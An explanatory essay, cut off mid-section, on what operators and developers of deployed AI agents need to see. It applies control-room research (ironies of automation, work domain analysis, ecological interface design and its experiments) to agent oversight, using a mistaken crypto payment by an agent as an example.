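# What operators of deployed AI agents need to see, and how it differs from what developers need

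## How the work of operators and developers differs

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. An operator supervises an agent while it does real work, and can stop it, correct it or take over from it. A developer builds or changes the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and limits. Both can consult the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning text, tool calls and results, but they may not both need it, or need the same parts of it. Engineers and psychologists have worked for decades on a similar problem in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants.

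A payment that went wrong in early 2026 involves the work of both operators and developers. An agent named Lobstar Wilde, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, should have sent someone 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth roughly $310. Instead, it transferred 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, 5% of the supply, according to BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026). The tokens were nominally worth $250,000 to $450,000, but the market for them was so thin that the realized value was closer to $40,000.

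Suppose an operator had been watching. The operator would have needed to know that the amount was about a thousand times too large, and whether the tokens had already gone. Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transfer without the recipient's cooperation, so the best intervention was to block the payment beforehand. (An intervention is an operator's action that changes what a running agent does or undoes what it did.)

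Pash, the agent's developer, had to find out what caused the loss. Pash's postmortem attributed it to a crash that wiped the agent's conversational state, after which the agent had no record of an existing token allocation and worked from the wrong wallet balance. Other analysts blamed a decimal error in OpenClaw, the software framework underneath the agent, that turned 52,439 tokens, the equivalent of 4 SOL, into 52.4 million. The repair depends on which explanation is right, and both may be. A crash would mean making the agent reload its saved state and read its balance afresh before it pays anyone, while a decimal error would mean fixing the code that handles token amounts. An operator would have been right to block the transfer in every case, and knowing the cause would not have helped with that decision.

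### The two jobs compared

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw much the same line in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight and is partly a response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In what they call real-time oversight, someone halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone watches the system over many tasks and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains it. They add a third layer for compliance officers, who enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold more than one of these roles. Gaube and colleagues also use "intervention" more broadly, to include retraining.

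| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should I step in now, and how? | Why did this happen, and what change would prevent it? |
| Time available | Often seconds or minutes, up to the next step that nobody can reverse | Hours to weeks |
| Unit examined | This run | Many runs, including repeats of the same task |
| Means of action | Stop, undo, correct, take over | Change code, instructions, tools, limits or training |
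| Cost of error | A loss now, or good work halted for nothing | The same fault in later runs, or a new fault that the repair introduces |

Operators examine a single run of an agent, while developers need to compare repeated runs of the same task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from the evaluation organization METR, contains an example. METR gave an agent built on GPT-5 a set of software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR can tell these groups apart because it normally runs each task six times. An operator who sees one failed run cannot tell from it whether the agent always fails at that task or failed by chance. This hardly matters for containing the damage, but it matters a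 great deal to a developer trying to repair the fault. A fault that appears every time is easy to reproduce, but if the fault is intermittent, one successful run after a repair is little evidence that the repair worked.

The actions available to operators and developers differ in their effects and in what they require of the person. Gaube and colleagues say an operator needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention has to be available and do more good than harm at that moment. Stopping an agent is not always safe. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping it leaves the customer without a flight. Process engineers know this problem well, since some plants can be shut down with little loss, while an aircraft in the air has to be stabilized.

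Operators may also be unable to undo an agent's mistakes. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when an agent makes a financial mistake, so an operator cannot count on recovering the money. A developer's mistake does less harm at first but can do more over a month, because a bad change affects every run that uses it.

### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

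Engineers call the operator's work supervisory control. A person sets the goal for an automatic controller, watches how it performs and steps in when necessary, while the controller makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. A refinery worker does this when setting a target temperature and leaving the valves to a computer, as does a clerk who tells an agent to pay the month's invoices. The division of the job into monitoring and intervention goes back at least to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles in 1978.

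*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, is the best-known account of what goes wrong in operators' work. In Bainbridge's account, designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and take over or call for help when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

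People monitor a display poorly when very little happens on it. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators have trouble taking over from an automated process because their skills fade without use and because they have not been following the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and has to act on minimum information. This is probably the most important of Bainbridge's points for display designers, because the first thing the operator sees has to provide the understanding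 they would have gained in that time.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better or faster than a person, and then asks a person to check it. Bainbridge argued that nobody can check in real time that a faster computer is following its rules, so the operator can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. An AI agent is harder to check in one respect, because for most of what it does there is no complete set of rules to check against.

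*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that these problems had persisted even though speed and reliability had improved. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies the ironies to current AI systems, drawing mostly on evidence from aviation and driving. For instance, drivers who use adaptive cruise control can take longer to respond to hazards. This evidence is a reason to expect the same problems with AI agents, but it does not demonstrate them.

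### Why nobody can watch every step

An operator can practically read each step as the agent takes it when the agent is looking up one order and issuing one refund, but not when the work is longer. METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR added an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

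A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were five times as fast, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take more than three hours to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours. The operator would have to stay alert for over six times Bainbridge's half hour, while checking work about five times as fast as a skilled person could produce it. Much easier tasks can also take longer than half an hour. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, gives a simulated running time of roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

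The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to traces, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happened, while a trace constantly fills with new text. The problem of pace does not depend on that limit, however, and close checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

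### A test for what to show an operator

A display for operators therefore has to leave out most of the run, and its designer needs a rule for what to keep. A simple rule is to keep information if it could improve an operator's decision about whether, when or how to intervene.

A small calculation shows how the test works. Suppose an agent is about to pay a $300 invoice. Holding the payment for a check costs $5 in delay and staff time, and the check always catches a wrong payment, which would otherwise lose the whole $300. If *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the check, the operator should hold the payment when

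*p* × *L* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / *L*.

Here the threshold for holding a payment is 5/300, or about 1.7%. Judging from experience, 1% of such payments are wrong, so by default the operator lets them through. If a line on the display shows that the payee's bank account does not match the one on file, and this raises the chance of error to 20%, the expected loss is $60 and the operator should hold the payment. That line passes the test. If another line shows that the agent's reasoning was unusually long, and this raises the chance of error to 1.5%, the expected loss is $4.50, still less than the cost of the check. The second line is accurate and is real evidence, but on its own it cannot change what the operator should do.

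The answer depends on how much money is at stake. For a $3,000 invoice, the threshold falls to about 0.17%, and the operator should hold the payment even before seeing either line. Information is then useful only if it could show that the payment is safe to release.

Information also has to change the operator's decision for the better. A fluent explanation of a wrong payment may well lead an operator to approve it instead of holding it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes the tendency behind this, which psychologists call automation bias. People accept an automatic system's output without questioning it, or fail to act unless the system prompts them. Good information can also arrive too late to be useful. An operator who received a perfect account of the Lobstar Wilde transfer a minute too late could not have stopped it. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers have to receive a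 cue, notice it and interpret it correctly, and that any delay before the cue appears on the screen leaves them less time to act.

The test may be too narrow if it counts only immediate decisions. Bainbridge's plant operators spent their first half hour taking in facts that changed no decision at the time but made them better operators. The test can allow for such knowledge because it improves later decisions, but this benefit is much harder to measure than that of a warning about a bank account. A designer who wants operators to have this knowledge will show some context that has no immediate use, and will have to guess how much to include.

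Information is useful to developers if it distinguishes between causes that need different repairs. In the Lobstar Wilde case, a log of the crash would meet this test but not the one for operators.

### What carries over from control rooms

Operators in nuclear and process control have long been in the position that operators of AI agents are in now. They supervise an automatic controller that usually works, and when it fails they may have little time and a lot to lose. Some failures are unanticipated events, which no procedure or alarm was designed for. Bainbridge also noted the irony that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover the situation. Researchers in these industries developed methods for deciding what a display should contain, including a five-level model called the abstraction hierarchy, and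 tested the resulting displays on operators.

Two differences limit what carries over from plants to AI agents. The first is that a plant obeys known physics, while no comparable equations predict what an AI model will do next. An engineer can use the flows in and out of a tank to calculate what its water level should be. If the gauge reads lower, the engineer knows there is a leak or a faulty instrument, even if nobody anticipated that particular leak.

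The second is that an agent interprets instructions. A temperature controller receives a number whose meaning is clear, whereas an agent receives a sentence that it may misinterpret. It can then carry out every step without a technical fault and still do something the user never wanted. The operator may be unable to see the evidence of that error. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) gives the example of a bank that may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

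Fortune (2026) describes an arrangement that payment companies have begun to work on, in which the agent's provider keeps the user's original request and converts it into limits that other systems can enforce. If a user only wants an agent to look for a shirt, the limits let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves the limits before the agent starts. If the conversion was wrong, investigators can later compare the limits with the original request. An operator could make the same comparison while the agent is running, if both are on the screen.

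## Work domain analysis

A work domain is the thing that people control, such as a power station, together with its purposes and limits. Work domain analysis describes the domain apart from any particular task or worker. Designers use it to decide what operators need to see, including during unanticipated events. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed the method in the 1960s and 1970s at Risø National Laboratory, which was then doing research to help introduce nuclear power in Denmark.

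### Origins at Risø

Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts that Rasmussen's group started with hardware and could design extremely reliable reactor equipment, but found that accidents still occurred. They reviewed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport to learn why. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. Workers made these errors in unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated or written instructions for. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

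That last finding is of limited help to a designer. An investigator can identify the reading that would have prevented an accident after it happens, but a designer has to choose the readings years earlier, without knowing which accident to prepare for.

The group then studied how people find faults, beginning with a field study of professional technicians who repaired electronic equipment. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) summarizes the findings of this and later studies. Workers switch between thinking about a system's purpose and its physical parts, and between the whole system and single components. They take different routes even through the same task, but one map of the system can accommodate them all.

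Designers can describe a system even when they cannot foresee every event that will happen in it. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, concluded that where work keeps changing, design cannot rest on an analysis of existing procedures. Design should instead give people the information they need to improvise within the system's limits.

### The five levels and their links

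Work domain analysis usually represents a system with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels, each in different terms. The original names for the levels come from process control. Rasmussen later proposed a second set of names that also suits settings such as hospitals and offices.

| Level | Newer name | What belongs there | In a heated water tank |
|---|---|---|---|
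| Functional purpose | Functional purposes | What the system is for, and the limits its surroundings impose | Supply as much water as customers demand, at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | The laws or criteria that decide whether the system achieves its purposes | Conservation of mass and of energy |
| Generalized function | Purpose-related functions | The general functions the system needs, whatever equipment performs them | Adding, storing, heating and removing water |
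| Physical function | Object-related processes | What each component can do, and its present setting | An inlet valve that passes up to 10 liters a minute |
| Physical form | Physical objects | Appearance, location and layout | Where the tank stands and where the pipes run |

The questions why, what and how link the levels. An analyst can start with an item at any level and treat it as the "what." The level above explains why it is there, and the level below explains how the system achieves it. If the "what" is heating the water, the "why" is the energy balance needed to keep the water at 40 °C, and the "how" is the electric heater.

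These links join parts of the system and leave out people's actions. Naikar and colleagues borrow an example from Kim Vicente, who developed the method further with Rasmussen. The hierarchy would include a fireplace, because it is a means of keeping a house warm, but not lighting the fire, because that is a task.

A separate dimension divides the system into parts. A plant consists of subsystems, which consist of components, and an analyst can describe each of these at any of the five levels. The two dimensions form a grid called the abstraction-decomposition space. People tend to move along its diagonal, considering the whole system when they think about purposes and single components when they think about physical objects, so they don't have to keep every valve in mind at once.

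### A heated tank, worked through

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, apply the method to DURESS, a laboratory simulation of a small water-heating plant. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep two reservoirs at 40 °C and 20 °C while meeting a demand for water from each. The example here uses a single tank based on the 40 °C reservoir, with invented numbers.

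Naikar and colleagues advise analysts to settle the purpose of the analysis, and how much time and money they have, before drawing its boundary. The boundary should enclose things that affect each other strongly and affect their surroundings less. There is no single correct boundary. In this example, it encloses the tank, its inlet valve, outlet pipe and heater. The waterworks and the customers are outside it, and the analysis includes them only as a supply of water at 10 °C and a demand of 5 liters a minute.

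To **fill the levels**, analysts begin with documents and general observation, which take little effort, and consult experts later. They should not rely on operators alone, because operators in a well-established plant may have stopped thinking about the constraints behind their routines and may know only the equipment functions they use. Engineers can supply the missing knowledge, and managers can explain the reasons for the rules. The last column of the table above shows the resulting entries for the tank.

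The analyst now links the entries by asking why each one is there and how it is achieved. The inlet valve has two links upward, because it adds water and, since that water is cold, also cools the tank. The goal of 40 °C depends on both the mass and the energy balance, while the amount of stored water depends only on the mass balance, so correcting the volume can upset the temperature. If the tank holds 500 liters at 40 °C and the operator quickly adds 100 liters at 10 °C, the mixture drops to 35 °C. It is therefore better to correct the volume first and then the temperature. Vicente and Rasmussen mention an experiment on a similar system in which most people needed 12 trials to discover this strategy.

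**Derive the variables.** The second level provides the equations. Let *V* be the stored volume in liters, *F* the inflow and *D* the outflow, both in liters a minute. Conservation of mass gives

change in *V* per minute = *F* − *D*.

Heating one liter of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules (kJ). If *T* is the temperature of the tank in °C and *P* the heater's power in kJ a minute, then conservation of energy gives

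change in stored energy per minute = 4.2 × *F* × 10 + *P* − 4.2 × *D* × *T*,

where the first term is the energy that arrives with the cold water and the last is the energy that leaves with the hot. This ignores heat lost through the walls. The temperature is the stored energy divided by 4.2 × *V*. When 5 liters a minute flow in and out and the tank stays at 40 °C, the heater has to supply 4.2 × 5 × 30 = 630 kJ a minute, or 10.5 kilowatts.

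Now suppose the tank cracks and loses 1 liter a minute. An automatic valve holds the volume at 500 liters, so it opens a little further and lets in 6 liters a minute. A thermostat raises the heater's power to keep the larger flow at 40 °C.

| Reading | Before the leak | With the leak | Alarm limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 5.0 liters/min | 6.0 liters/min | 2 and 9 liters/min |
| Outflow | 5.0 liters/min | 5.0 liters/min | 2 and 8 liters/min |
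| Stored volume | 500 liters | 500 liters | 450 and 550 liters |
| Temperature | 40 °C | 40 °C | 38 and 42 °C |
| Heater power | 10.5 kW | 12.6 kW | 14 kW |
| Inflow minus outflow, minus the change in volume | 0 | 1.0 liter/min | No sensor measures this |

Every gauge is within its limits. Demand varies during the day, so an inflow of 6 liters a minute is normal, and the system still meets its purposes. The leak shows only in the mass balance. With 6 liters a minute coming in and 5 going out, the tank should gain 10 liters in ten minutes, but the gauge still reads 500 liters.

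The missing water could also be an instrument error. If the inlet meter were reading too high and the true inflow were 5 liters a minute, the energy balance would require only 10.5 kilowatts from the heater. The heater is drawing 12.6, the amount needed for 6 liters a minute, so the inlet meter is probably right. A leak, an outlet meter that reads too low and a stuck volume gauge all remain possible. The equations aren't enough to distinguish between them, so somebody has to inspect the tank.

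The operator can use the lower levels to work out how long this can wait. At its maximum of 15 kilowatts, the heater can keep about 7.1 liters a minute at 40 °C. Customers take 5 liters a minute, so the water will start to cool once the leak exceeds about 2.1. The inlet valve could replace the lost water until the leak reached 5 liters a minute. As the leak grows, the temperature will therefore drop well before the volume does, although a person would naturally watch the volume during a leak.

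An operator of this tank therefore needs to see the demand and the target temperature, both balances, the flows and the heating rate, and each component's setting beside its maximum. Traditional control rooms showed only sensor readings, each on its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this leaves out quantities that no sensor measures directly, and that operators often cannot work these out during a fault. Ecological interface design addresses how to draw such quantities so that people can read them at a glance.

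The calculation did not require anyone to have foreseen a crack, and a drain valve left open would produce the same missing liter. Vicente and Rasmussen's main argument for the method is that the conservation laws also hold during abnormal events, so the operator can still reason from them when no procedure applies.

The argument has limits, some of which Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge. A fault can make a property important that the designer never included. For example, dirt entering the tank through the crack would not change either balance. Measurement error also hides small faults. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, their combined error can reach about 0.2 liters a minute, and the operator cannot distinguish a smaller leak from a badly calibrated meter.

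### The contrast with task analysis

Task analysis, the more common method, takes a job people are expected to do, breaks it into steps and lists what each step requires. For the tank, the start-up task might be to open the inlet valve, wait for 500 liters, switch on the heater, wait for 40 °C and open the outlet. The operator needs a volume gauge and a thermometer for these steps, but doesn't need to compare the inflow with the outflow. A display built from this list would therefore show only the row of normal readings in the table.

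Naikar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a house. An analyst who watches the residents come home will record that they enter through the front door, but may never see someone who forgot the keys climb through a window. A plan of the doors and windows shows both ways in. Vicente and Rasmussen add that a display designed around one sequence of steps may hinder an operator who prefers another.

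The contrast is somewhat unfair to task analysis, because a careful analyst would anticipate leaks and write a procedure for them. Task analysis is weak on faults the analyst does not anticipate, and the Risø accident review suggests that those matter most.

Work domain analysis is also incomplete without some study of tasks, because the abstraction hierarchy does not show which of its many variables an operator needs at a given moment. A designer who wants to display only what could improve an intervention still has to select from the hierarchy. Work domain analysis is the first of five parts of cognitive work analysis. The others cover the activities that the work requires, the strategies for carrying them out, the division of labor, and the skills that workers need.

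### Lind's objection

Vicente and Rasmussen argue that analysis can and should settle the content of a display, and that experiments should test only its form. Much then depends on the analysis, because experiments may never test for something it omits. Two competent analysts who study the same plant may not produce the same hierarchy.

Morten Lind of the Technical University of Denmark questioned this in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003). Using examples from power plants, Lind argued that the levels and the relations between them are only vaguely defined. Lind recommended that analysts stop assuming a fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify them. In *Means and ends of control*, Lind also calls automatic controls, such as the tank's inlet valve, a deep problem for means-end analysis in general.

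Even DURESS shows this vagueness. The operator must avoid spilling or boiling the water. Vicente and Rasmussen mention this as a limit on how the operator may pursue the system's purposes, but leave it off their diagram. Another analyst could reasonably enter it as a purpose, or as a criterion one level down. The choice matters because a designer who worked only from Vicente and Rasmussen's diagram might not show how close the tank was to overflowing.

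Published hierarchies vary. Moïse, Thomaidis and Guillemette (2019), in *Revue systématique de la littérature sur les domaines de travail*, examined 32 from journal articles. Twenty-two had five levels, six had four and four had three. Each level had five to seven names besides its original one, and the names varied most for abstract function and generalized function. This supports Lind less than it seems to, because some of the new names merely translate the levels into the language of a trade. A medical model, for example, has "anatomy" in place of physical form. Naikar and colleagues recommend such translations because experts in military systems found the standard names meaningless. A better test would be to give several analysts the same system and compare the hierarchies they produce.

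Defenders of the method have given different replies. Rasmussen came to believe that the five levels are necessary and sufficient. Vicente considered them useful in many applications but saw no reason they should suit every system, which concedes part of Lind's point. Naikar and colleagues tried to make the procedure more explicit. In their version, the analyst collects the things workers reason about, groups them into categories, sorts the categories by kind, and arranges the kinds so that each is a means to the one above. A new level has to introduce a different kind of concept. Placing "boiling pasta" below "cooking" only adds detail, which they say is a common mistake among beginners. They acknowledge that the procedure needs further work.

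The objection is more damaging for some systems than for others. For the tank, physics determines what belongs at the second level, and any competent engineer would write down the same two balances. Naikar and colleagues place systems on a scale from causal, where natural laws govern behavior, to intentional, where policies, conventions and people's aims do. Hospitals and offices lie toward the intentional end, as does most of the work that companies give to AI agents. There the second level holds criteria such as staying within budget, and analysts have more room to disagree about which criteria count. The hierarchy's loose definitions make it hard to check, but they also allow people to use it outside power plants, and Lind warned that sharper definitions would reduce the range of systems to which the method applies.

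### What an analysis costs

Rasmussen and colleagues, who originated the method, described the work analysis that precedes a design as "lengthy and costly." Fifteen years later, Naikar and colleagues reported that the method was still generally used only by people who had helped to develop it or could be apprenticed to an expert, and that even the experts found it laborious. The work was laborious partly because project teams had to invent a procedure as they went along, so Naikar and colleagues wrote one down.

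They also suggest that a team short of time can narrow the boundary of the analysis, or stop after a first version based on documents and general observation, provided that this is better than no analysis. Using the result more than once also saves effort. For an Australian airborne early-warning aircraft, one model was used to compare design proposals, design the crew and plan tests.

It is less clear that other people can reuse an analysis. Moïse and colleagues compiled their list partly so that designers could adapt an existing hierarchy, and *One Work Analysis, Two Domains* (Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen, 2013) explored how to carry a related kind of analysis over to a second field. But 21 of the 32 hierarchies describe causal systems, so designers have much less to borrow for office work. A finished analysis may also go out of date. *Work Domain Analysis* (2024), an online essay, describes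 a hypothetical young engineer who inherits one while designing the next generation of an air operations center, and raises the question of whether it would reflect the new technology or even be in a usable form. The tank's mass balance will never need revising, but its table of valves and limits will be wrong as soon as somebody replaces the heater.

Whether the analysis is worth the expense also depends on what it adds to a design. Naikar's *Work domain analysis*, a book from Australia's defense research organization, DST, contains three case studies of the method's impact, uniqueness and feasibility. Naikar thinks industrial applications such as team design have had an impact, but notes that they lack empirical evaluation. The exception is display design, which researchers have tested in controlled experiments.

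## Ecological interface design and its results in control rooms

Ecological interface design is a method of drawing a system's constraints on the screen so that operators can see them instead of working them out. Designers use work domain analysis to decide what the display should show. Vicente and Rasmussen, who devised the method, expected it to help most during unanticipated events. Researchers have tested this on students in laboratories and on professional operators in simulators of real plants.

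The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology founded by James Gibson, which studies how animals and people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. A person can see that a chair is fit to sit on without measuring it. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to see the state of a plant in much the same way, and they explain this by comparing two instruments. A ruler gives only lengths, so a person who wants the area of a shape must take several measurements and know a formula. A polar planimeter measures the area of any flat shape directly. Traditional control rooms are like the ruler, because operators have to combine single readings. To show how awkward this is, Vicente and Rasmussen imagine someone tying a pair of laces by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoe and has to watch 15 meters, which give the three coordinates of each arm, each lace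 and the shoe, so it would be hard to notice that a lace had snapped.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

*Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) bases its method on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behavior. Skill-based behavior is practiced movement that needs little conscious thought, such as steering a car. In rule-based behavior, a person recognizes a cue and takes the action that goes with it. When no rule fits, people need knowledge-based behavior, which is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works.

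Knowledge-based reasoning is slow and prone to error, but operators cannot avoid it during an unanticipated event. The method therefore has two goals. A display should not make people think harder than the task requires, and it should support all three kinds of behavior. Each kind has a design principle:

| Behavior | Example from the heated tank | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Adjusting the inlet valve until the level settles | Let operators act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer |
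| Rule-based | Opening the inlet valve when the volume falls below 450 liters | Turn the system's constraints into visible shapes that operators can recognize |
| Knowledge-based | Working out why more water enters than leaves while the volume stays the same | Show all the levels of the abstraction hierarchy and the links between them |

The principle for rule-based behavior matters because an ordinary cue can be right for years and then mislead. Operators may learn that normal readings mean the plant is healthy. In the leaking tank of the previous section, every gauge read normal, so an operator following this rule would have done nothing. If the cue is the mass balance, a rule such as "investigate when water is missing" also works for leaks nobody foresaw.

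Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that making a display very easy to read at a glance might make problem solving harder. In that case, they would give up some of the ease, because the risk of disaster is highest when operators have to reason for themselves. They leave it to later research to establish whether designers face this choice.

### A mimic diagram and the display that replaces it

A mimic diagram, the standard display in process control, is a drawing of a plant's pipes and equipment with readings beside them. The one for DURESS, the laboratory plant with two heated reservoirs, shows the valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs with their settings, levels and temperatures. It leaves out the flow rates of water and heat, as well as the mass and energy balances.

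The ecological display keeps the drawing and adds a bar for the flow through each component. If a valve is open but its flow bar reads zero, the operator can see that something has blocked it. The larger change is three linked graphics beside each reservoir, one each for mass, energy and temperature.

The mass graphic is a box with a bar along the top for inflow, a bar along the bottom for outflow, and a scale up the side for stored volume. A line joins the ends of the two bars. When inflow and outflow are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should hold steady. When more water enters than leaves, the box looks like a funnel, wider at the top, and the volume should rise. The line leans further as the difference grows.

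For the leaking tank, the line would lean as if the tank were filling, but the level would not move. The operator would not have to subtract anything, though they would still have to notice the mismatch.

The energy graphic works the same way, except that its top bar has two parts, one for heat from the incoming water and one for heat from the heater. The third graphic, between the two boxes, shows how the temperature depends on the stored energy, measured from 0 °C, divided by the volume.

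The graphic shows this division as a diagonal line that gets steeper as the volume rises. A horizontal line runs from the current energy to the diagonal, then turns down to a temperature scale. When the operator adds 100 liters of cold water to the 500-liter tank, as in the earlier example, the energy rises by 5% but the volume rises by 20%. The horizontal line moves up slightly but meets the steeper diagonal sooner, so it turns down to 35 °C. The operator can see that the added water cooled the tank.

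The same layout helps operators find faults. Suppose the temperature of a reservoir changes unexpectedly. If the diagonal has moved, the cause lies in the mass balance. If not, the operator checks the energy box to see whether the input or the output has changed. If the input has changed, the two parts of its bar show whether the water or the heater is responsible. The operator can narrow the search to one part of the plant this way without checking every component.

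Operators of DURESS can see the balances but can control the plant only through its valves, pumps and heaters. Vicente and Rasmussen suggest that it would be better to let people act at whatever level they are viewing, but this would require automatic controllers to translate high-level commands into component settings. Operators can already give an AI agent a high-level command, such as to spend no more than $500, but they still need to see whether it is staying within that limit.

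### The laboratory experiments

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) reports the first experiment to compare a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with another kind of display. Novices and experts in heat and fluid flow watched DURESS behave normally, develop faults or change at random, then had to diagnose what had happened and recall the plant's state. Memory was a useful measure because experts tend to remember meaningful patterns in their own field better than novices do, but have less of an advantage with random ones. Vicente concluded that the ecological display supported problem solving better than a display of physical variables alone, because it better matched how experts think about the plant. This is fairly indirect evidence about operators, since remembering a plant's state is different from controlling it.

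A six-month experiment with a later version, DURESS II, came closer to an operator's work. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that participants started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults, using either an ecological display or a mimic diagram. Those with the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. There were also large differences between individuals.

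Hajdukiewicz and Vicente criticized this kind of experiment in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*. A failed valve may be a serious problem for one participant and go unnoticed by another who isn't using that valve, so participants don't all face the same fault. Better performance during faults also doesn't prove that a display helps people adapt to new conditions. A display that saves two minutes in both familiar and new conditions is better in general, not better for adapting. To show that a display helps people adapt, an experimenter has to find that new conditions slow its users down less than they slow users of the other display.

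They tested this with sixteen engineering students, eight with each display, who each operated DURESS II for about 25 hours. On every trial, the students had to start the plant, bring both temperatures and both outflows to their targets and hold them there for five minutes. After 60 trials, nearly all under normal conditions, the experimenters made the components respond anywhere from ten times faster to ten times slower. The change varied from trial to trial, in the same sequence for every student.

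Completion times rose by 24% for the group with the ecological display and by 43% for the group with the mimic diagram. The time spent oscillating around the targets before settling rose by 58% and 112%, respectively. The displays made little difference to how long participants took to first reach the targets, which nearly doubled in both groups. The ecological display seems to have helped people steady the plant, but at first, in normal conditions, its users overshot the targets by more than the other group did.

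Two of the eight people with the mimic diagram adapted well anyway, because they had found a shortcut. They set the first heater equal to the demand on the first reservoir, and the second heater to a third of the demand on the second. This works because, with supply water at 10 °C, heating a liter to 40 °C takes three times as much energy as heating it to 20 °C. Operators can evidently make up for missing information by reasoning when the calculation is this easy, but most plants have no shortcut so simple.

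The second experiment tested whether people were using the shapes. Sixteen new participants learned the ecological display. For the last 20 trials, the experimenters kept changing the scales on either the mass and energy graphics or the individual components. The plant behaved as before, but equal flows no longer produced a vertical line for the first group. Completion times rose by 33% when the graphics were unreliable and by 14% when the component scales were. The participants had therefore come to depend on the graphics, as they are meant to with this method. This dependence also means that such a display can do more harm than a mimic diagram's separate gauges when the shapes are wrong, as they would be if a sensor failed.

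### Professional operators at a petrochemical simulator

Results from university students running a small simulated plant are weak evidence about professional operators. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested professionals on an industrial simulator, where they monitored the process, diagnosed faults and responded to them. They used the plant's current display, an ecological display based only on work domain analysis, or one that added information from a task analysis.

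Operators with either ecological display finished faster and took fewer control actions than those with the current display, but only those with the combined display also diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores. This complicates the case for work domain analysis, because adding task information should not have made a difference if the analysis had identified everything operators need for diagnosis. The students in the six-month experiment did diagnose faults better without task information, perhaps because they had much more practice or because DURESS is much simpler.

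*Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design* (Jamieson, Miller and colleagues, 2007) describes how they designed the combined display. The result suggests that a screen showing a balance or limit should also indicate what operators usually do about it.

### The Halden experiment

The most realistic test took place at the Halden Reactor Project, a research program in Norway with a full-scale simulator of a working nuclear plant. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports results from six licensed crews, recruited from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

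The crews used three types of display, all with the same alarms. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced displays kept the same mimic diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics chosen by process experts. The ecological displays followed the full ecological interface design method but covered only part of the plant, so their users had to use traditional displays for the rest.

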